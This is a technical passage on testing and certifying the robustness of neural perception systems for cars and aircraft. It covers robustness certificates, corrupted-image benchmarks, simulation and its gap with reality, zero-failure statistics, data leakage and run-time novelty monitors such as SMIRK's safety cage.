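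Their method assumes a simple ReLU network that receives the state directly, such as position and speed. A camera-based system has to infer the state from a picture, so the proof would need a mathematical description of how each state looks to the camera. Another group of competition tasks, on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, uses a generator for this description. The generator produces the picture from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that vary the scenery. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks, but each task checks the network's output at a single moment. The competition tasks that cover a system's movement over time have two to six state variables and no camera.

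### A valid certificate and a failed task

Even a correct proof can be about the wrong property. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested networks that infer from brain signals which movement a person is imagining. The certificate was a limit on how far a network's output could move when the signal changed by a given amount. At one size of change, an attack reduced the accuracy of one network, EEGNet, by 25.7%, while the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested.

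The small network from earlier shows why there is no contradiction. Its Lipschitz constant is 3.42, so a change of 0.2 in the input provably moves the score by at most 0.68. But the score starts at 0.56, so it can still fall below zero and reverse the answer. Bindra certified how far the output can move without comparing that distance with the margin, a comparison that a local robustness proof requires. The result is a warning about loosely chosen certificates and does not refute local robustness proofs. A safety engineer who receives a certificate should ask exactly which property it covers.

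A proper local robustness proof also covers only individual images, whereas the example requirement for the animal detector concerned encounters, permitting one miss in 200 in fog. Certificates for 66% of a set of test photographs do not yield such a rate, because the uncertified images may or may not cause errors and the next deer will appear in a photograph outside every certified region. Estimating the rate takes statistics from representative test data. Computing a new certificate for each image as the car drives shows how stable the detector's answer is, but not whether it is right. In thick fog, the picture may be an almost uniform grey, and small changes to it will not make a deer appear. The detector could then report that nothing is there, with a large certified distance, in every image until the car reaches the animal.

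## What can testing, simulation and statistics show about robustness?

In the SMILE survey, Borg and colleagues asked 49 engineers how promising they found five kinds of solution, and the engineers rated simulated test cases highest. Eighteen called them extremely promising, 12 chose the next level down, "moderately", and eight gave no rating. Probabilistic methods, which include uncertainty estimates and confidence intervals, came last, with a median rating of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for each of the others.

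The workshops had supported the same conclusion. Writing tests by hand does not scale, and Borg and colleagues expected engineers to need massive simulation to cover both ordinary traffic and rare, dangerous situations. But the two ratings are hard to reconcile, because a long list of passed tests means little until someone calculates what failure rate it rules out, and that calculation is a probabilistic method.

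### Corrupted images

A corruption benchmark measures how far a network's performance falls as its input images get worse. Engineers take photographs with known correct answers, use a program to add an effect such as fog, blur or sensor noise at several strengths, and compare the network's score at each strength with its score on the originals. KITTI-C, a benchmark described in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), has 27 such effects for cameras and lidar, at five strengths each.

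In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier papers and used 32 of them to test two networks. One network labels each pixel of a road scene by category, such as road or vehicle. Its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. It scored 0.66 on unaltered images. In artificial fog it averaged 0.56, with a low of 0.29. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, lowered the average to 0.41.

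The other network drove a simulated car along ten roads, with each effect at five strengths. It finished every road with unaltered pictures. With snow added, it finished only 15 of 50 runs, but with impulse noise it finished 48. The labelling network showed the opposite pattern, with snow barely lowering its score. The two networks do different jobs, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Still, the difference is a good reason not to substitute a perception score for a test of the whole vehicle.

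The scales used to set the strength of an effect are a weak point of these tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) combines a ready-made fog effect with a grey mask of 10%, 30% or 50%. Neither scale can be converted into metres of visibility, so tests that use them could not check a requirement for fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres.

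Real photographs avoid artificial effects, but engineers can't control the weather in them. In a test by Mahin and colleagues on real bad-weather pictures, fog reduced the detectors' average scores by at most 3%, while rain reduced them by 19% to 35%. This doesn't show that fog is harmless, because fog can range from haze to near-zero visibility. The DENSE collection is more useful here because its fog pictures have recorded visibilities of 20 to 100 metres.

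Percentage losses can also mislead. Mahin and colleagues ranked Faster R-CNN as the most robust of their five detectors because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score in bad weather. YOLO11m kept 75%, but it started from a higher score and still scored higher in bad weather, at 0.51 compared with 0.45. An engineer choosing between them for a car that has to drive in bad weather should compare their scores in those conditions.

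### Changing the weather and expecting the same answer

Corruption benchmarks need photographs that someone has labelled with the correct answers. Metamorphic testing works with unlabelled pictures. Engineers apply a change that should not affect the answer, such as turning sunshine into rain, then run the network on both versions and record a failure if the answers differ too much. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) names DeepRoad as an early example for driving. The consistency requirement that Hu, Salay and colleagues derived from human eyesight works on the same principle.

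Someone has to decide how large a change in output counts as a failure. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in a robot's output into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large ones as failures. It leaves the thresholds to experts in the application and suggests stricter ones where safety is at stake.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco ran a driving test with this structure, although they present it as a test of generalisation. One network drove the same simulated roads in different weather, completing 64% of them in clear weather, 42% in rain, 35% in snow and 14% in fog. Since the roads were the same, the weather is the obvious explanation for the extra failures.

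The clear-weather figure also shows a limit of metamorphic testing. The network failed on 36% of the roads in good conditions. Because metamorphic tests check only whether answers stay consistent when conditions change, they would miss a car that leaves the road in both sunshine and fog.

A car should slow down in fog, so a test that requires the same speed as in clear weather would penalise good driving. To avoid this, *AutoMT* (2025) keeps a database of rules, each specifying a type of road, a change to the scene and the behaviour expected of the car. Language-model agents then match the rules to driving scenes.

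The altered picture must also still show the same scene. If an image generator removes the deer along with the sunshine, the test will wrongly fail a detector that correctly stops reporting a deer. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to produce new versions of driving scenes. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco left such generators out of their tests because they often changed colours and textures unrealistically.

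### Searching for a crash in a simulator

A simulator lets engineers test the whole car, including how it brakes and steers after its detector has made a mistake. Most randomly chosen runs would be uneventful, so search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. For the animal detector, engineers might describe a scenario by the density of the fog, the speed of the deer and the distance at which it steps into the road. They run a batch, record how close the car came to the deer in each scenario, then slightly alter the scenarios with the closest calls and run those. After enough rounds, some of the close calls may become collisions.

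Searching for failures can turn up the same accident repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports that AV-Fuzzer, an existing search tool, found collisions that were mostly of one type. It proposes searching first for a variety of conflicts, meaning situations that could lead to a collision, and then for a collision within each. *Dynasto* (2026) adds that the failures should be plausible. Engineers would learn little from a crash with a deer running at 100 km/h, which almost no car could avoid.

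The search also covers only the variables that engineers include. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose these variables themselves, without drawing on crash records. If nobody includes fog density, the search cannot find crashes that happen only in fog. Because the search needs many runs, it also depends on each simulation taking little compute.

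Engineers can use fewer runs when they retest a system. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca, Ali grouped sections of road by their shape and by how the car behaved on them, then selected tests from the groups. This reduced testing effort by up to 89% and kept most of the scenarios that caused failures. The method works well for a quick check of new software, but in a final safety check the omitted failure scenarios matter more than the time saved.

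Search results do not give a failure rate. If 40 of 200 scenarios end in a crash, this does not mean the car crashes in 20% of its encounters, because the search was designed to find crashes. A search that finds no crashes is also hard to interpret, since a better search might have found one.

### Road trials

*Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) places road trials last, after simulation and closed test tracks. Test tracks are safe and repeatable but lack the variety of real traffic. Public roads provide real weather, sensors and people, but trials there expose those people to the failures the trials are meant to find.

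Test distance alone does not show that a driving system is robust. One trial in the literature that Borg and colleagues reviewed took a prototype called BRAiVE from Italy to China. Companies have since driven millions of test kilometres, but Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues still conclude that nobody can be sure of having found every dangerous rare case. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) states that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

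### Three divided by n

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the animals it meets, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector with a high miss rate would be very unlikely to do this. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

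Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p = 3/n. After 300 encounters without a miss, engineers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 100.

Verifying the limits derived earlier for the animal detector takes far more than that. As before, the table assumes one animal encounter per 1,000 hours of driving and fog in 1% of encounters.

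| Limit | Tests needed without a failure | Driving time on ordinary roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 200 encounters in fog | 600 | 60 million hours |
| 1 miss in 20,000 encounters outside fog | 60,000 | 61 million hours |
| 1 miss in 10,000 encounters overall | 30,000 | 30 million hours |
| 1 collision in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 30 million hours |

Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years of continuous driving for one vehicle. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need to drive day and night for 3.4 years without a collision.

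Staging encounters is much quicker. If engineers can set one up every two minutes, on a track or in a simulator, 30,000 take 1,000 hours. This speed is probably the best argument for the survey respondents' preference, provided the staged encounters resemble the real ones.

Even a good detector can also easily fail a test that allows no misses. A detector that misses 1 animal in 20,000 has half the miss rate that the overall limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about 1 in 285,000. Engineers can plan a longer test that allows one miss, which takes about 47,400 encounters, but the detector that misses 1 in 20,000 would still pass only about 32% of the time.

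### What breaks the calculation

The bound, like a certificate, applies only to one set of weights. When Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco trained their driving network further on corrupted pictures, its success rate in fog rose from 14% to 57%, so the earlier tests no longer described the network. A team that retrains its detector after a miss at encounter 25,000 has to start counting again from the beginning.

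Starting again with a new version after each failure raises the chance that a detector will pass by luck. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck. If a team tests ten such versions, one after another, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even though that version is no better than the ones the team rejected.

The test conditions must also represent those in which the vehicle will drive. Thirty thousand failure-free encounters on summer afternoons don't show how it will perform in fog, and neither would more summer tests.

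Independence is the easiest assumption to violate without noticing. A camera that takes ten images of each deer produces 30,000 images from 3,000 encounters. Even if the detector gets every image right, the results support an upper limit of 1 missed encounter in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. Encounters can also depend on each other. If engineers collect their 600 fog encounters on six mornings, and the outcome depends mostly on how thick the fog was that day, they have closer to six independent tests than 600. Six tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 39%.

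### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to use statistics of this kind to approve AI systems. They point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to manage risk but do not put a number on acceptable risk. Under their proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer must then show by sampling that the system stays within the limit.

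The sampling uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes a picture that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong class would cross a set threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many pictures from one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin for sampling error. Like randomised smoothing, the method needs only the network's outputs, but it estimates how often random disturbances cause an error and does not guarantee that no disturbance within a given distance will cause one.

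Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among sun glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example includes no measured failure rates.

The method assumes that the scores follow a bell curve even where there are no data. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 copies would rarely include a score beyond four. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some scores do not fit a bell curve even after transformation, and that random sampling can miss a narrow pocket of failures.

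In reported checks on small aircraft networks, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. In a test on text, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters for common failures, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure probability of one in a billion.

The sampling margin is an even bigger obstacle at that level. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that does not account for failures being rare. For a margin t and 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3/t² samples. With t at one in a billion, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. The zero-failure calculation would need 4.6 billion tests for the same confidence. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative". A limit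 of 1 in 1,000 would take only 2.3 million samples, so the proposal looks workable for modest limits but not for the one in its own example.

RoMA starts from correctly classified images, so it does not count pedestrians whom the detector misses even before the image is disturbed. The limit is per hour of operation, but the sampling gives a probability per disturbed image, so someone has to work out how many image errors make a braking failure. The certificate also lapses when the developer updates the system or the operating conditions change, although repeating the test requires no access to the weights.

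### From the simulator to the road

A million simulated encounters without a failure put a tight bound on the failure rate in that simulator, but the rate on the road may differ. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap between simulation and reality. They distinguish false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator's model of the world.

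In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found both errors with a small model car on an indoor track. They ran the same obstacle courses on the track and in a simulation built to match it. They also tried two compromises. In one, the real car received simulated sensor data as it drove. In the other, called mixed reality, software inserted simulated objects into the data from the car's real sensors. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

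| Driving system and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-based, obstacles in and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

For the lidar-based system, the researchers traced the difference to perception. When they gave the system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulator had supplied cleaner sensor data than the real lidar. The camera-based network was trained on real images, so its results may have differed in simulation because the simulated images were unlike its training data.

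These numbers are small. If the lidar-based system had the same failure rate in both settings, all four failures would occur in the real runs by chance about 4% of the time. An indoor track is also very different from a motorway. Even so, the camera-based results are evidence against correcting a simulator with a fixed safety margin, because the same network did far worse on one simulated course than in reality and far better on another.

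Results can also differ between simulators. In the corrupted-image experiment, the driving network completed 30% of its runs in snow in the Udacity simulator and 96% in Donkey Car. With altered contrast, it completed 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. The researchers had trained the network separately for each simulator, so these gaps reflect different training as well as different software. Ali converted more than 32,000 road scenarios to run in another simulator and reproduced the shape of the roads almost perfectly, but the pass and fail results still diverged substantially when different driving networks ran them. One system's failure in a scenario therefore doesn't show that the scenario is hard for other systems.

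How much the gap between simulation and reality matters depends on how engineers use the simulator. If they use it to find failures, they can repeat each one on a test track, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. If they use it to show that failures are rare, they are relying on the passes, and nobody repeats 30,000 passes on a track. If they compared only pass and fail results, they would need about 30,000 matched real encounters to show that false confidence arises in fewer than 1 in 10,000, which is the amount of real testing they had hoped to avoid by using a simulator.

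The 2026 review describes Sim2Val, a method that combines simulated runs with matched real ones to improve an estimate of real performance. It uses a statistical technique called control variates, which works if simulated and real results rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9 and there are plenty of simulated runs, engineers need only about a fifth as many real runs for the same precision, but at zero correlation the simulated runs do not improve the estimate. Measurements, such as the distance at which the detector first reports the deer, are more useful for this comparison than pass-or-fail results because they carry more information.

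### Test pictures the network has already seen

Even a test on real photographs can give a false result if training used information from the test pictures, a problem called data leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. All six who worked directly on data and models had encountered leakage, in industry or in earlier academic projects, but the four who worked on system design and verification had not.

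The usual cause was the way engineers divided their images. One engineer had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. But a car's camera records a continuous stream. At ten images a second, each validation image has neighbours taken a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that both neighbours are also in the validation set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the other 91% of validation images have a near-copy in the training set.

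The network can then score well by memorizing scenes. Suppose, as an invented example, that it finds 99% of the deer in scenes it has trained on and 80% in new ones. If 91% of the test pictures come from familiar scenes, its test score is about 97%. The engineers would expect it to miss 3 deer in 100 on the road, but it would miss 20, because the scenes there are new. The 3/n rule doesn't correct this error, because it assumes that the test encounters are drawn from the same driving the car will do later, and most of these test pictures come from training scenes instead.

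Data leakage is especially misleading about robustness. If pictures from a single foggy morning end up in both the training and test sets, the network may do well on the foggy test images because it has learned that morning's road. One engineer interviewed by Babu and colleagues counted images from the same view, weather or time of day as leakage, even if they were not identical. That engineer's team had found driving data recorded at one location in different directions. Another interviewee described data that engineers had re-split so often that no untouched test set remained.

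Several interviewees became suspicious when results looked too good, for example in situations with little training data. Others described more systematic checks, such as comparing pictures with the help of CLIP or using GPS records to group pictures taken in the same area. CLIP is a network that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. To prevent leakage, the interviewees split the data by time and place and favoured a fixed test set, ideally from locations that do not appear in training. They said that leakage had inflated their results, but the study does not measure by how much. Those who had met the problem in industry said they had caught it in pilot projects, well before production, though interviews can't reveal cases that nobody caught.

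Splitting the data by time and place causes a problem when a condition is rare. If a company's cars have recorded thick fog on only one morning, all of those pictures must go into either the training set or the test set. The detector will then be either untrained or untested on thick fog.

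## What can a system do at run time when an input is unfamiliar?

A detector that was never trained on thick fog may still be safe to use if the car can recognise thick fog and stop relying on the detector. The SMILE project chose this approach and planned to develop a safety cage, a run-time monitor that hands control to a simpler, conventional function when the learned component is no longer trustworthy.

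In Englund and colleagues' plan, the cage monitors the network's input and checks for signs that the network's output is unusually uncertain. If the network enters a region where it could cause a dangerous situation, the cage triggers a safe action, such as continuing under conventional software with reduced performance. They chose a cage because they believed the system and the traffic were too complex for engineers to prevent every failure in advance. The cage would also collect the images for which the network's output is most uncertain, to help engineers decide what training data to gather next.

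### Moving the strict requirement to the monitor

Englund and colleagues hoped the cage would also solve a problem with safety integrity levels, the grades of rigour that standards require. Nobody knows how to develop a network with millions of weights to a strict level. They proposed splitting the safety requirement so that the network would only have to meet ordinary quality-management standards and the cage would meet the strict part. Engineers could verify a simple, deterministic cage by conventional methods and might even prove it correct.

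The car standard ISO 26262 permits such a split only if the components are sufficiently independent and each can meet the safety requirement by itself. If the requirement is that the car must not run into animals, the cage must prevent the collision even when the network misses the animal completely. A radar that brakes for any large object might do this at low speed. A monitor that only recognises unfamiliar images can't, because it raises no alarm when the network misses a deer in an ordinary image.

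It is just as important that the cage and the network fail independently. If the network fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the cage misses 1 failure in 1,000, the two together fail once in a million encounters, provided their failures are unrelated. If the fog that makes the network fail also makes the cage miss half of the failures, the two together fail once in 2,000 encounters.

The split is easier to justify for false alarms. Engineers could add a rule that the car brakes hard only if the radar also detects an object. The rule is simple to verify, and it stops the car from braking hard for a shadow regardless of why the network mistook the shadow for a deer. But it also stops the car from braking hard for a real deer that the radar misses.

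### How a monitor scores novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. Most turn the input into a single score.

One common score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should rebuild those well and others badly. The monitor subtracts each rebuilt pixel from the original, squares the differences and averages them. If three pixels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 come back as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the error is (0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017. The method is less accurate for images on the edge of what the autoencoder has learned.

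Another score measures distance in feature space. The detector's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, which the monitor compares with those of the training images. If one feature averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a new image with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and accounts for how they vary together. A simpler version sorts the training images into groups, records the range of each feature in each group, and flags any new image that doesn't fit all the ranges of at least one group.

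The model's own confidence is the score that needs the least extra computation, because the network already produces it. A classifier usually converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the monitor flags an image if the highest percentage is low. However, a network with only the classes "deer" and "no animal" must divide the 100% between them even when the image is unlike anything in its training data, and it may still give one of them 99%. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores in which the highest percentage did best overall, but no score was best on all data and networks.

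Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ. Five networks take about five times as much computation as one, and networks trained on the same pictures may all give the same wrong answer. A variant that takes less computation runs one network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, and suitable only for verification and for systems with low integrity levels.

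### Thresholds and false alarms

Whichever score the monitor uses, engineers have to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. But a monitor with rates that sound good can still be nearly useless if unfamiliar images are rare.

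Suppose that 1% of 100,000 frames from a car's camera are unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The monitor catches 950 unfamiliar frames, misses 50, and raises 4,950 false alarms, which make up 84% of all its alarms. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 familiar frame in 36,000.

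Waiting for five flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 90 hours if they were independent. But an odd-looking bridge that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next ten as well. Waiting also delays the response to a real hazard by nearly half a second.

Catching 95% may not be enough either. In the earlier example, the animal detector failed in all the conditions its engineers had not listed, and the car had to recognise those conditions in 59 of 60 encounters, or 98.3%.

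Engineers also need unfamiliar images to set the threshold, but they cannot collect examples of what nobody has anticipated. They use stand-ins, such as artificially corrupted photographs or images of objects left out of the training data, and the threshold may work better on these than on the unfamiliar images the car encounters in use.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

The third SMILE project built a safety cage into SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published the code, the data and the full safety case. The team kept the operating conditions very simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

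*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians. When the radar detects an object the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

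This cage runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone but can't help if the network misses a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the separate problem of predicting such misses. SMIRK also has no conventional function that can take over, so if the cage rejects an object, the car does not brake and the driver is the fallback. The team's hazard analysis partly supports this choice, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can hardly counteract sudden, unnecessary braking.

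The team used basic shapes such as cubes, cones and pyramids as unfamiliar objects. They set the threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, where the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of outliers in the validation data. They switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a pedestrian.

Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

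| Measure | Limit in the requirements | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid and reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Without it, the system would have failed the requirement on false detections. But the autoencoder also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972.

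The safety case lists all the requirements as met, but the network with the autoencoder does not meet the requirement for runs of five images as written. It had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs. The requirement allows this in only 1% of runs, but the results table uses a limit of 3%.

About 92% of the additional misses caused by the autoencoder involved the road worker. The network had recognised him correctly, but the autoencoder rejected him as too unlike the pedestrians in its training data, probably because of his work clothes. In the developers' own tests, which used two figures in ordinary clothes, it had added only 20 misses. A threshold that added few misses in one test therefore added many in the next. Once the cage has rejected an object, it also ignores that object in all later images, so a single mistake can cancel the braking for a real person.

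In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, the complete system braked at the first opportunity every time. Two ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The car never braked for the shapes. The results are encouraging, but even if the 25 encounters were representative, they would show only that the system fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of cases.

The team acknowledges that little in the simulated scenes varies except the clouds, that every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and that it has not systematically analysed how the safety case would apply to a real car. Weather is another gap. An early version of the autoencoder processed the whole image and looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a cone took up so little of the image that it barely changed the score. The final version processes only the detected object,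 so it is much less suited to recognising that the car has left its operating conditions.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

The network was right about the road worker, although he was unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue from experiments on standard image collections that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs. They propose judging a monitor by the wrong answers it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same test and notes that networks usually get some of their own training images wrong.

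Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied this test to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, which showed 79 runways it had not trained on. They tried three monitors. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the range given in the stated operating conditions. The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and flags extreme values. The third checks whether the network's features lie within the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

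The table gives the results as percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many errors each monitor would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
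| Network features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but largely by rejecting 41% of the images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Only the feature monitor did much better than chance. The other two, which respond to unusual flight positions and unusual pictures, did not predict the network's errors well on this test set.

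This is a harsh way to judge the position monitor, whose purpose is to keep the system within its operating conditions. If engineers have verified the network for only one range of approach angles, they have no evidence about other angles, so rejecting an image from outside that range is justified even if the network's answer is correct.

The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. In the densest artificial fog, the network erred on 29.3% of images. The image-property monitor caught nearly all of these errors (28.1% of images), while the feature monitor caught only 8.0%. But the image-property monitor also rejected about 94% of the images the network got right (66.6% of all images), so it let through only about one foggy image in twenty. Under medium frosted blur, the network erred on 38.6% of images, and the image-property monitor caught the error on only 6.0% of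 images. An engineer who had tested this monitor only in fog would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch errors.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. Their stated operating conditions also exclude fog. This argument does not apply to ordinary images, and they conclude that the monitors currently reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

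Novelty detection is not designed to catch a network's errors on familiar images. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating conditions, and a rare European sign may appear in few of the training images. But the network may also fail to learn a sign that its training data covered, and that sign would not be novel. Ordinary testing can largely make up for this weakness, because engineers have plenty of familiar images and can measure how often the network gets them wrong. Novelty detection is therefore most useful for inputs that the test set lacks.

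### Checking the monitor

SMIRK's autoencoder is a neural network, which undermines the plan to give the strict requirement to a simple, deterministic cage. Engineers can't interpret its weights any more easily than the pedestrian detector's, and it learned from the same images. Tesla's warning for poor camera visibility was also a run-time monitor, and it missed glare and dust, according to NHTSA's initial findings.

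Testing a learned monitor takes a large supply of unfamiliar situations. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 60, engineers would need about 180 independent encounters without a miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar situation they tested. If they retrain the detector, a monitor that relies on the detector's features has to be set up and tested again.

Simple rules avoid much of this work. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify a monitor that compares sensor readings with fixed limits. A car could use fixed limits for speed, location, rain or time of day. Such rules cover only conditions that someone has written down and a sensor can measure, so they suit the strict requirement better than the search for unknown hazards. A reasonable design would use fixed rules for the stated operating conditions and add a learned monitor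 as a safeguard that the safety case does not depend on.

Experience from other industries suggests that running monitors takes considerable effort. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Seventy-seven percent said they monitored their systems in use, but only 47% mainly used automated methods. About a third of the participants answered an open question about difficulties. They most often mentioned extra work and cost, including fatigue from false alarms. The next most common difficulty was the complexity of setting up monitors, including choosing thresholds.

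Few of the respondents worked on systems similar to cars. Education was the most common field, and a monitor in their work typically alerts an engineer, who then looks for the cause. Only 16% said that finding and fixing a problem took less than a day. The survey is therefore better evidence about the burden of false alarms than about safety cages. Naveed and colleagues also describe an earlier study of safety-critical systems, based on ten interviews. Its participants reported that run-time checks were unclear and that safety standards lacked technical guidance on monitoring.

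### After the alarm

A correct alarm helps only if the car can then do something safer. SMILE left the design of the safe action to a later project, and in SMIRK the action was not to brake. That is acceptable in a system that assists an attentive driver, but a driverless car that ignores an unfamiliar object could hit it.

Stopping is the usual suggestion, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind. If it hands over to a driver who needs ten seconds to take control, a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres first, and the driver may see no better through the fog than the camera does. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. On approach, the crew can usually climb away and try again, but they need enough fuel and another way to find a runway.

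False alarms make the choice harder, because every fallback carries risks. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 emergency stops on a motorway leads to a collision. A monitor that triggers one unnecessary stop every 100 hours would then cause one collision every million hours, which is ten times the limit in the earlier example of one collision with an animal every 10 million hours.

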